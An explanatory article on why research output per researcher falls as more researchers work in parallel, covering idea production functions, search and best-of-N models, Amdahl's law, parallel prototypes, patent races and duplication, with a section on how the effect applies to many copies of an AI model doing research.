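# Duplication and diminishing returns among researchers working in parallel

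## What the stepping-on-toes effect is

The stepping-on-toes effect is the fall in output per researcher when more researchers work at the same time. It occurs because duplicate ideas, unlike duplicate objects, add little value. Two chairs built to the same design are worth twice as much as one, but if two research teams each draw up the same blueprint for that chair, the second blueprint is worth almost nothing, because any number of workshops could already build from the first.

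Economists call ideas nonrival because one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. The growth economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that a firm can therefore double its output by building an identical factory with identical machines and workers, without a second copy of the design. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, applies the same test to research. A manufacturer with twice the inputs can at worst repeat what it already does and sell twice as much, but a laboratory that repeats its work still has only one result. Extra researchers therefore speed progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them in parallel and combine their findings.

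### The idea production function

Growth economists express this in an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new knowledge from the number of researchers and the knowledge they already have:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows.
- L is the number of researchers at work at that moment.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.
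- λ (lambda), the duplication exponent, converts the number of researchers into effective research effort, L^λ. A value of 1 means no loss, and lower values mean larger losses.
- β (beta), the difficulty exponent, is how fast further progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues credit the equation to a model that Jones published in 1995. The best-known growth models of the preceding years, including the one behind Paul Romer's Nobel Prize, had in effect set β to zero. In those models, a constant number of researchers could raise knowledge by a constant percentage every year forever, and a growing number would make growth speed up, as Jones explains in *Growth and Ideas* (2004). Many papers write φ (phi) in place of 1 − β, and Jones has used both.

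When λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas they produce from a given stock of knowledge. When λ is below 1, the number of new ideas less than doubles. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this the stepping on toes effect, a counterpart to the older image of researchers standing on the shoulders of their predecessors. The algebra also allows λ above 1, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way. Jones's 2021 version permits this, while Jones and Williams cap λ at 1.

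The exponent makes a large difference to what extra staff can achieve:

| λ | Pace with ten times the researchers | Output per researcher, compared with before | Increase in researchers needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 16% | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 40% | 3.2 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 56% | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100% | 2 times |

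Economists call λ an elasticity, meaning that one percent more researchers raises the pace by about λ percent. Because the exponent λ is fixed, each tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the pace by the same factor. With 100 times as many researchers, the pace is 10 times as fast if λ is 0.5, but only about 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.2. Estimates of λ differ widely.

### Four causes behind one number

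The exponent combines at least four kinds of loss that have little in common except that they grow with the number of researchers.

Repeated work is the most obvious source of the stepping-on-toes effect. Jones and Williams distinguish accidental from deliberate duplication. Two researchers may unknowingly develop the same improvement in inkjet printing. Or several firms may know they are all working on the same faster computer chip and continue because the patent or the head start goes to whoever finishes first. Better communication would prevent many accidental duplications but do little to stop firms from racing each other.

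Researchers who want to avoid repeating each other's work have to find out what the others are doing, which takes time away from research. If everyone keeps in touch with everyone else, a group of ten has 45 pairs to maintain, and a group of 100 has 4,950. Real organisations avoid most of those conversations by using managers, small teams and written records, but these take up working hours too. According to Trammell, a million AI researchers would still have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine their work.

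Some work also cannot start until other work has finished. Trammell gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it within ten minutes, because someone has to find a possible improvement, put it in place and test it, and doubling productivity will probably take several such rounds. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, and 20 days of that work must be done in sequence while the other 80 can be divided perfectly among any number of people. Ten people would finish in 28 days, 3.6 times as fast as one person. A hundred people would need just under 21 days, 4.8 times as fast, and no number of people could finish in less than 20.

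Estimating λ from the first tenfold increase in that project gives 0.55, while estimating it from the second gives 0.13. A constant λ is therefore an approximation, and probably a poor one over very large changes in the number of researchers. Trammell objects to the standard growth models for this reason, since in them enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, however low λ is. Trammell instead proposes a ceiling, with effective research effort limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing and recombining their work. An accurate simulator of the factory's production line would count as such technology because it would let engineers test many changes at once. If Trammell is right, an estimate of λ from small teams may be too high for very large ones.

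The last kind of loss comes from adding weaker projects and weaker researchers. A laboratory with money for ten projects picks the ten that look best, and with money for twenty it goes further down its list. Something similar happens with hiring. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) infer the ability of American researchers from their earnings. Researchers' share of the labour force has tripled since the 1960s, and Ekerdt and Wu estimate that their average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because so many more people went to college. As part of their evidence, they show that people who move out of research earn less than those who stay, which suggests that researchers near the margin are weaker than average. On these figures, tripling the share of the workforce in research supplied only about one and a half times as much research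 ability.

The loss from weaker recruits lowers λ if L is the number of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu instead measure L in units of ability, so in their equation the loss lowers L and leaves λ unchanged. Two studies can therefore report different values of λ even if they agree on what happened.

### Losses at one moment and losses over time

The difficulty exponent β covers a different problem, which grows as knowledge accumulates. It is easy to confuse with the stepping-on-toes effect because both make research look less productive. The simplest way to distinguish them is to imagine a laboratory that changes the size of its staff while its knowledge stays the same, and then one whose knowledge changes while its staff stays the same.

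Suppose a laboratory grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 overnight. Its stock of knowledge has not yet changed, so β does not affect the change in pace. If λ is 0.5, research speeds up by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10, and the stepping-on-toes effect accounts for the whole shortfall. If the laboratory instead keeps the same 100 researchers for thirty years, L^λ stays constant, so λ cannot explain any slowdown. The percentage rate of progress still falls, in proportion to A^(−β). Each time knowledge doubles, that rate halves if β is 1 and drops by about 13% if β is 0.2.

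Jones compares the second situation to fishing in a pond that holds only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. But old discoveries also help researchers make new ones, and β measures the net effect. When β is between 0 and 1, a larger stock of knowledge lets each researcher add more in absolute terms, but not enough to keep up the same percentage growth. When β is above 1, each researcher's absolute additions shrink as the stock grows.

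Computer chips are the standard example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Jones converts this into a β of roughly 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, β is roughly 3 if λ is 1.

That "if" matters because in both cases the number of researchers and the stock of knowledge rose together over decades, and a long period of steady growth determines only the ratio between λ and β. The American record fits λ = 1 with β = 3 exactly as well as it fits λ = 0.5 with β = 1.5. Estimating λ by itself requires something closer to the overnight surge, which seldom happens in real laboratories.

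### More researchers or faster researchers

The duplication exponent applies to the number of researchers working at once (parallel labour), not to how fast each one works (serial speed). The same amount of extra work could produce very different amounts of progress, depending on whether it comes from adding researchers or from each researcher working faster.

With λ at 0.5, increasing a group from ten researchers to 100 raises the pace of research by a factor of about 3.2. If the original ten could instead think, write and run experiments ten times as fast, the pace would rise by a factor of ten, because they would do the same work in a tenth of the time. They would have no new colleagues to consult or to duplicate their work. The steps that must happen in order would also go faster, which hiring cannot achieve.

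Researchers get the full gain from thinking faster only if the rest of their work speeds up too. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast but still waits a week for each experiment gains far less than tenfold. Trammell similarly argues that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but that shortening any one experiment takes something like faster chips.

The equation handles differences in researchers' ability badly. It measures research effort in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible. The equation is more reliable for comparing different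 numbers of similar researchers.

### Copies of an AI model as researchers

AI companies may soon have very large numbers of similar researchers. A company that holds an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can run as many identical copies as its compute, the processing power of its chips, allows. Each copy can work as an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. In Tadepalli's model, getting more research out of the same compute has an effect like population growth among automated researchers. That population could grow very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. The effect of a millionfold increase in researchers would depend on λ. If the exponent held over such a range, research would go about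 16 times as fast at λ = 0.2 and about 32,000 times as fast at λ = 0.75, which is why λ matters so much in forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself. λ may also differ between copies and people. The millionth copy is as able as the first and doesn't need years of training, but Trammell warns that copies of today's models also share their biases, which makes them more likely to try the same things. Copies also make the overnight surge a practical experiment. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period.

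## Why extra parallel attempts add less: search models

Growth economists usually assume a value for λ or estimate it from data. In search models, the amount each extra researcher adds is instead derived from simple assumptions about what researchers do, such as picking a project or testing a design. Returns diminish in these models even if all researchers are equally able and spend no time on coordination. In most of these models, λ also falls as the number of researchers rises.

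### Choosing projects without coordination

Suppose a field has M equally promising projects, and each of N researchers picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. One researcher misses a given project with probability 1 − 1/M, and all N miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. The average number of projects with at least one researcher is therefore

M · (1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)

With 100 projects, ten researchers cover between nine and ten of them, 100 researchers cover about 63, and 200 cover about 87. The second hundred researchers add only 23 projects because most of them pick a project a colleague is already doing.

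Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, simulated this kind of search with random throws at a dartboard of 100 cells, each with a different payoff. In runs of 100 throws, about 36 landed on a cell that an earlier throw had hit, which matches the formula. A manager who gave every researcher a different project would avoid these repeats until the projects ran out.

Real researchers may overlap more than they would if they chose projects at random. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that everyone in a field can read about many of the possible strategies for solving a problem. This makes it easy for people to converge on the same ones. Suppose half of the 100 researchers choose among the ten most fashionable projects and the other half choose among the remaining 90. Together they cover about 48 projects instead of 63.

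Heavy duplication does not always mean a low λ, because λ depends on how the share of duplicated work changes as the number of researchers grows, not on how large that share is. If the number of good projects grows in proportion to the number of researchers, about 37% of researchers repeat someone else's work however many there are. Doubling the number of researchers then doubles the number of projects covered, so λ is 1.

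The formula also undervalues repeated work when attempts can fail. If one team has a 50% chance of solving a problem, a second independent team with the same odds raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 75%. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* treats some duplication as justified for this reason.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

In much applied research, different attempts succeed to different degrees and people use only the best one. A plant breeder may test thousands of seedlings to find one variety worth planting. Making N attempts and keeping the best result is usually called best-of-N.

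*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats each trial as a random draw from a distribution of possible results. It proves that another trial always adds something on average, but less than the trial before it, because a trial helps only if it beats all the earlier ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that after K independent attempts, the chance that the next one is a new best is about 1 in K, whatever the distribution. For the same reason, in a stable climate, today has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hotter than each of the previous 1,000 days.

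How much an extra attempt improves the expected best result depends on the distribution, especially its upper tail, which contains the rare, very good results. In an exponential distribution, the expected best of N attempts equals the average result multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, so the tenth attempt adds a tenth of an average result and the hundredth adds a hundredth. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thinner tail, and a Pareto distribution has a heavier one. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of a result above x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so a smaller α makes extreme results more common.

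| Attempts | Best from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above average | Best from an exponential distribution, in multiples of the average | Best from a Pareto distribution with α = 2, in multiples of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.5 | 28 |

The last 900 attempts add less than half as much as the first ten when draws are normal, but they more than triple the best result when draws are Pareto. The exponential and Pareto columns are almost the same at ten attempts, so a small experiment could easily fail to show which kind of tail a research problem has.

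The profits from innovation have a fairly heavy tail. *Uncertainty and the Size Distribution of Rewards from Innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) describes them as highly skewed, and Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits in the samples economists have studied. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve, usually fits such data best. Its tail is heavier than the exponential but lighter than the Pareto, so each tenfold increase in attempts still multiplies the best result, but by a smaller factor than the previous one. Profits also depend on consumer demand, so the technical quality of inventions may have a different tail.

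The upper tail of possible payoffs matters even to someone who tries one thing at a time. In Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. The "alpha" process costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. "Omega" costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. Yet the department does slightly better by starting with omega (56.3 against 55.9), because a success would end the search and alpha would still be available after a failure. Weitzman shows that the best order in which to try projects depends on their costs, delays and possible high payoffs, but not on how bad their bad outcomes are.

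### Attempts made now and attempts made earlier

The expected best of 1,000 draws is the same whether 1,000 people each make one attempt today or one person makes 1,000 attempts over a career. Some of the diminishing returns in a best-of-N model should therefore count toward the difficulty exponent β instead of λ.

Sugarcane breeding in Barbados shows how the returns to search fall over time. Evenson and Kislev recount that breeders there, selecting plants from random crossings, released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912 but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 they also began crossing plants deliberately for particular traits. Over the next ten years, the old programme needed about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety, while the new one needed 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. The breeders had already searched the old population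 thoroughly, and a new population restored much of their productivity before its returns also began to fall.

In Kortum's (1994) *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, new ideas arrive in proportion to the number of researchers currently at work, and improvements become rarer only because earlier researchers have already tried so many ideas. Doubling the number of researchers overnight would therefore double the rate of improvement at first, so λ is 1.

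Whether a real surge would behave like this depends on its size. Suppose researchers have already made 1,000 attempts at a problem, with results from an exponential distribution. Ten more attempts in the coming year would raise the best result by about 0.01 times the average result, and 100 more would raise it by 0.095, almost ten times as much. A thousand more would raise it by 0.69, and 10,000 more by 2.4, only 3.5 times as much. The implied λ is 0.98 for the step from ten to 100 attempts and 0.54 for the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Returns to extra researchers therefore diminish very little when their attempts are few compared with earlier ones, but much more when their attempts outnumber all earlier ones.

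### Steps that must happen in order

The 100-day project described earlier, with its 20 days of work in strict sequence, follows a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, made the argument about computers with many processors. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among N workers and the rest must happen in order, the work gets done faster by a factor of

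1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Adding researchers can never speed up a project by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work that can be done in parallel. If 5% of the work must be done in order, the limit is 20. If such a project needs 1,000 hours of work, ten researchers would take 145 hours (6.9 times as fast as one) and a hundred would take 59.5 hours (16.8 times as fast).

Under Amdahl's law, λ for a small increase in staff equals the divisible work's share of the total time at the current staffing level. With ten researchers, the divisible work takes 95 of the 145 hours, so λ is 0.66. With 100 researchers, it takes 9.5 of the 59.5 hours, so λ is 0.16. Doubling the staff to 200 could save less than five hours.

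*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to people who direct AI agents. In Liang's model, the part of the work that happens in order consists of the decisions that an agent cannot predict and a person has to make. If these decisions took up 5% of the work, no number of agents could make it go more than 20 times as fast. Liang assumes this bottleneck and does not measure it, and accepts that software tests or machine-checked proofs could remove much of the human checking. The limit rises as AI models take over more of the decisions.

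The limit applies to finishing one fixed project sooner. A laboratory could also keep the same deadline and attempt more, which computer scientists describe with Gustafson's law. If 100 researchers spent 50 hours on steps that must be done in sequence and then 950 hours each on divisible work, they would get through about 95 times as much as one person in the same time. Extra staff are therefore much more useful to a field with many separate questions than to one where each question depends on the answer to the last.

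### Attempts that resemble one another

The best-of-N figures above assume that attempts are independent. Researchers who trained in the same place or rely on the same data are likely to have similar ideas, so their attempts will tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose each normal draw is the sum of a part common to all the researchers and a part individual to each. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the common part. Picking the best attempt can improve only the individual part, because the common part is the same in every attempt. The standard deviation of the individual part is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole draw, so the gain from best-of-N is multiplied by the same factor.

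At ρ = 0.8, the gain from 100 attempts falls from 2.51 standard deviations to about 1.12, slightly less than five independent attempts would give. Even 1,000 attempts at this correlation gain only 1.45, less than ten independent ones. The chance of a breakthrough falls more sharply. If a breakthrough requires a result two standard deviations above average, the chance that 100 attempts produce at least one falls from 90% when they are independent to about 17% at ρ = 0.8.

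Such a correlation may not show up in an estimate of λ. With normal draws, it cuts the gain by the same proportion at every group size. Moving from ten attempts to 100 multiplies the gain by 1.63 whether ρ is 0 or 0.8, so an estimate of λ based only on those gains would be the same in both cases. With lognormal results, the correlation does lower λ, because the factor √(1 − ρ) applies to the logarithm of the best result. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 attempts is typically about 12 times as good as the median attempt when the attempts are independent, but only about three times as good when ρ is 0.8. Copies of one AI model share biases, so their attempts are likely to have a high ρ.

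Researchers who run tests one after another can use some kinds of correlation between results. If similar designs tend to perform similarly, a failed test suggests trying a different kind of design next. Researchers who run all their tests at once can't use the results to choose what to test. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, see this similarity as the reason to use AI predictions in a search for new drugs or materials, since a model can predict which untested candidates look promising.

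### Which models give a constant λ

The table below shows the λ implied by each tenfold increase in independent attempts, assuming no earlier work on the problem. For normal draws, output is the gain over a single attempt, so the first increase has no λ.

| Model | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among 100 projects | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Best-of-N, normal | – | 0.21 | 0.11 |
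| Best-of-N, exponential | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Best-of-N, Pareto with α = 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Amdahl's law, 5% in sequence | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

Only the Pareto distribution gives a nearly constant λ. The best of N Pareto draws grows in proportion to N^(1/α), so λ approaches 1/α as N grows. Because the idea production function has a fixed exponent, it describes a search with a Pareto tail well and the other searches in the table poorly, at least over large changes in N.

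The exponent 1/α may be very small. Kortum derives the same exponent for the effect of all past research on productivity, and notes that statistical estimates of it are generally below 0.1. If the Pareto model is right, then α is above 10, and doubling all past research would raise productivity by no more than about 7%.

Jones's model can sustain growth with thinner tails. It treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients, so ten ingredients allow 1,024 combinations and 20 allow more than a million. If the recipes' values are drawn from an exponential distribution, a society that evaluated every combination would double its best result each time it doubled the number of ingredients. Parallel researchers may then be worth more together than the number of their attempts implies. But Jones still has to assume a value of λ for how fast researchers can evaluate new ingredients, so the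 model moves the stepping-on-toes effect to that evaluation without explaining how large the effect is.

The two accounts make different predictions about patents. By the 1-in-K rule, the number of improvements per year stays constant if the total number of ideas that researchers have tried grows by a steady percentage. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, set out to explain this pattern: over four decades, American research employment had grown sixfold while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. For a constant number of patents to produce steady growth, each must be about the same percentage better than what came before, which requires a Pareto tail. In Jones's model, individual improvements are small and their number has to rise. As evidence, Jones points to large increases in patents and academic publications. The trend depends heavily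 on which patents are counted. Kortum left out foreign inventions, and acknowledged that all patents granted in the United States would have shown a clear upward trend.

### When failed attempts are worth paying for

Even when λ is low, an extra attempt may be worthwhile, particularly if it is cheap and a success would be very valuable.

The economist Richard Nelson made this case in 1961 with the example of an air force that wants a new fighter aircraft. As Scherer recounts it, the air force can build several prototypes at once and finish only one. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test, and each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Finishing any other design costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. Nelson also assumed that the air force would pay $1 million to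 avoid each month of delay.

| Plan | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prototype | 40% | $90m | 58 months | $148m |
| 2 at once | 64% | $88m | 51 months | $139m |
| 3 at once | 78% | $91m | 46 months | $137m |
| 4 at once | 87% | $96m | 44 months | $140m |
| 5 at once | 92% | $104m | 42 months | $146m |
| Up to 3, one after another | 78% | $80m | 66 months | $146m |

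Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, even though the air force always throws one of them away. Once delay counts as a cost, the best plan is to build three and discard two. Scherer added the last row, which shows a plan Nelson had not considered, building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good design. This costs less than any of the parallel plans but takes longer. On these figures, parallel prototypes are better only if a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars.

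Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, had already concluded that the air force should run parallel projects when it seeks a large technical advance, is very unsure which approach will work, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. In the much more expensive American atomic bomb programme, officials in 1942 backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. Their view of which was most promising changed several times. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but proved so difficult that officials cancelled the planned factory less than a year later. Four methods continued into production.

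Parallel attempts can be profitable even when nearly all of them fail. Scherer considers experiments that cost $1,000 each and have a 1% chance of success, where one success would bring in $25,000 a year for over two decades. If all the experiments must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108. On average only about one succeeds, and there is a one in three chance that none does, but the expected profit is roughly a third of the most the invention could earn. Spreading the experiments over two years raises the profit substantially, because an early success makes the second batch unnecessary, but spreading them over three or four years adds little more.

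Duplication can be a reason to make more attempts. When throws at Scherer's dartboard cost $4,000 each, researchers with perfect aim would stop after 29, once they had hit every cell worth more than $4,000. With random aim, average net payoffs were highest at 100 throws, the most Scherer tried, because many valuable cells remained untouched. At higher costs, the best number of throws was smaller and the results were erratic.

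Agrawal and colleagues find that faster tests help sequential search more than parallel search, because quick results reduce the delay while still letting researchers stop after a success. They therefore expect researchers to search in parallel when tests are slow and in sequence when tests are fast. Governments have begun to fund "self-driving" laboratories that run fast tests in sequence. In these laboratories, an AI model chooses an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one.

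## Races for one prize and overinvestment in research

The air force in Nelson's example paid for every prototype, so it had reason to stop once another was no longer worth the money. Companies competing for the same invention each decide separately whether to try. A company can profit from joining the race even if its entry barely raises the chance that anyone succeeds, because it may win a prize that would otherwise go to a competitor. Competitors may therefore make many more parallel attempts than a planner would pay for.

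### Seven laboratories or nineteen

Suppose an invention is worth 100 to society and the winning laboratory receives all of that value as its prize. Each laboratory pays 5 to enter and has an independent 20% chance of success. If several succeed, one of them gets the prize at random.

A planner adds the nth laboratory only if the value it adds covers its cost:

100 · 0.2 · 0.8^(n−1) ≥ 5

The term 0.8^(n−1) is the chance that all the other laboratories fail, which is the only case where one more success matters. The seventh laboratory adds 5.24 and the eighth adds 4.19, so the planner stops at seven.

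A company deciding whether to enter looks instead at its expected share of the prize:

100 · (1 − 0.8^n) / n ≥ 5

With 19 laboratories, each can expect 5.19. With 20, each could expect only 4.94, so entry stops at 19.

Increasing the number of laboratories from seven to nineteen raises the chance of producing the invention from 79% to 98.6% but reduces the net value from 44 to less than 4, because the extra twelve cost 60 and add only 19.5 in expected value. The eighth laboratory expects to receive 10.40 but adds only 4.19. The other 6.21 comes out of the expected winnings of the first seven.

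If total output is proportional to N^λ, the last researcher adds only λ times the average output per researcher, but a competitor who expects an equal share of the total earns the average. At λ = 0.5, free entry would attract four times as many researchers as a planner would hire.

### Patent races

Real companies also choose how much to spend, and spending more can bring an invention sooner. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models this as a race among identical firms. Each firm makes a single payment at the start, which sets its chance of finishing the invention each year, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, change one main assumption of Loury's model. Their firms may pay a fixed cost at the start, but they also keep paying every year until one of them wins.

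This change reverses one of Loury's main results. In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, although the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the interest rate is 10%, there is no fixed cost, and a firm's success rate per year is one tenth of the square root of its spending. A firm working alone would expect to wait five years for success if it spent 4, and two and a half years if it spent 16.

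| | Two firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Each firm pays once, at the start** | | |
| Spending per firm | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| Expected wait for the invention | 17 months | 6 months |
| **Each firm pays until someone wins** | | |
| Spending per firm per year | 12.9 | 22.5 |
| Expected wait for the invention | 17 months | 2.5 months |
| Expected total spending per firm | 18.0 | 4.7 |

With more rivals, each firm is less likely to win, which lowers the return on money it pays in advance. If the firm pays as it goes, more rivals also shorten the time it has to pay, so it can afford to spend faster. In this example, expected total spending per firm falls under both assumptions, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Loury's assumption that firms pay in advance suits a laboratory whose main cost is equipment it must buy before starting, while Lee and Wilde's assumption that they pay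 as they go suits one that mainly pays salaries and can stop when a rival wins.

The models also differ on the size of laboratories. Suppose research has increasing returns at first, perhaps because a laboratory needs a minimum amount of equipment to achieve anything. In Loury's model, firms enter until expected profits reach zero, and each ends up smaller than the size that gets the most speed for its money, while in Lee and Wilde's model firms are larger than that size.

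In both models, however, each firm spends more than a planner would want for a given number of firms. The planner gains from extra spending only because the invention arrives earlier, whereas a firm also gains by beating its rivals. If two firms pay at the start, a planner would have each spend 4 instead of 12.3 and would accept a wait of 30 months instead of 17. If they pay as they go, the planner would have each spend about 3.2 a year instead of 12.9.

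This waste can occur even when λ is 1. In both models, doubling the number of firms while each spends the same amount halves the expected wait, so the pace of research doubles. But society needs the invention only once, and getting it a few months sooner may not be worth the cost of another laboratory.

In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) study how fast firms do research, how many independent laboratories they run and how much risk they take. In their analysis, competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the best level for society, but competition in selling existing products reduces it. They also find that firms in a market may do research too fast and take too little risk, so a race may lead to the wrong kind of research as well as too much of it.

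### Crowding into the wrong projects

In the models above, more firms can always enter. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) instead assumes a fixed number of researchers who choose among problems of different value. The total number of researchers therefore cannot be too high in this model, but too many of them may work on the most attractive problems.

Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. Suppose one problem is worth 150 and the other 100, and each researcher has an independent 50% chance of solving whichever one they choose. If they split up, the total expected value is 125. If they both choose the better problem, it is 112.5, because they have a 75% chance of solving it. Yet both will choose it, since each can then expect half of 112.5, or 56.25, and would expect only 50 from switching. The second researcher adds only 37.5 to the total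 by working on the better problem, but would add 50 by working on the other. With these chances of success, competitors will both choose the better problem whenever it is worth at least a third more than the other, while a planner would assign both to it only if it were worth at least twice as much.

Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the losses can be much larger over time. When one researcher solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it has to spend resources moving to a new one. Competitors also solve the best problems too early, because a researcher who waits may lose a problem to someone else, while a planner could safely leave it until next year. Patents do not help, because the losses come from the lack of rights over unsolved problems, and patents cover only solutions. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing less profitable lines of research.

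In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find a different distortion, in which firms race towards easy but less valuable inventions, and also pursue difficult ones if they can keep more of the value. As Hopenhayn and Squintani point out, researchers in that model can switch projects at no cost and do not duplicate each other's efforts, so it is best for everyone to work on the most valuable project first. Whether crowding onto the best project is a mistake therefore depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's efforts.

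Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, illustrate the attraction of easy projects with a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because the first has already met part of the need. Developing the vaccine first yields 13 in total, and developing the drug first yields 11. But a firm with many rivals has little chance of winning the second invention, so the more firms there are, the more each wants to win something first, which favors the drug because it is easier to develop. Larger rewards can make the problem worse by attracting more firms.

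Bryan and colleagues fitted this model to data on firms that worked on Covid-19 projects between January and June 2020, mostly before governments introduced large vaccine subsidies. They estimate that a planner would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines. If firms had earned the full social value of their inventions, only 10.2% of that gap would have remained. By this estimate, racing diverted effort from vaccines, but it mattered much less than firms' inability to capture most of a vaccine's value. The split between these two causes depends on the model, since nobody can observe what the planner would have chosen.

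### When winners capture only part of the value

The race to 19 laboratories assumes that the winner receives the invention's full social value. Inventors usually receive less. Customers may value a product at more than its price, and other researchers can learn from it without paying. If the invention is still worth 100 to society but the winner gets only part of that, fewer laboratories enter:

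| Share of the value the winner receives | Laboratories that enter | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 14 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 8 | 43.2 |
| 45% | 7 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 2 | 26.0 |

At 45%, the shortfall in the winner's reward exactly offsets the incentive to race, and competition produces the seven laboratories a planner would choose. At 30%, only two laboratories enter, even though each of the next five would add more than it costs. Duplication alone therefore does not show that a society does too much research.

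Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen that the social return to innovation is about twice the private return. This estimate already accounts for the profits that innovators take from competitors, so it points to too little research overall and does not correspond to the 50% row in the table.

### Jones and Williams's estimate

Jones and Williams tried to measure the balance for the whole American economy. Their model contains four distortions, each arising because a firm ignores some effect of its research on other people. They calculated how much research spending would change if firms took each effect into account while ignoring the other three:

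| Distortion | What firms ignore | Change in research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus appropriability | Benefits that users receive beyond what they pay | +140% |
| Knowledge spillovers | Help to later researchers | +16% to +36% |
| Creative destruction | Profits taken from the makers of older products | −24% |
| Stepping-on-toes effect | Lower output from other researchers working at the same time | −50% at λ = 0.5 |

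To explain creative destruction, Jones and Williams describe a computer that controls a car engine. The engine needs redesigned parts that do the same job as the old ones. The inventor profits from selling both the computer and the new parts, but only the computer makes the car better. Inventors also know that someone will eventually replace their products, which discourages research, but this effect is weaker because the loss comes later.

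λ determines the size of the stepping-on-toes distortion. Each firm in the model expects doubling its spending to double its results, and does not account for how its extra work makes other firms' work less productive. Taking this effect into account would cut spending by a fraction 1 − λ.

In a typical version of the model, with an interest rate of 7% after inflation, firms spend 6.6% of output on research whatever the value of λ. The best amount for society depends on it heavily:

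| λ | Best research spending, as a share of output | Compared with what firms spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 0.99 times |
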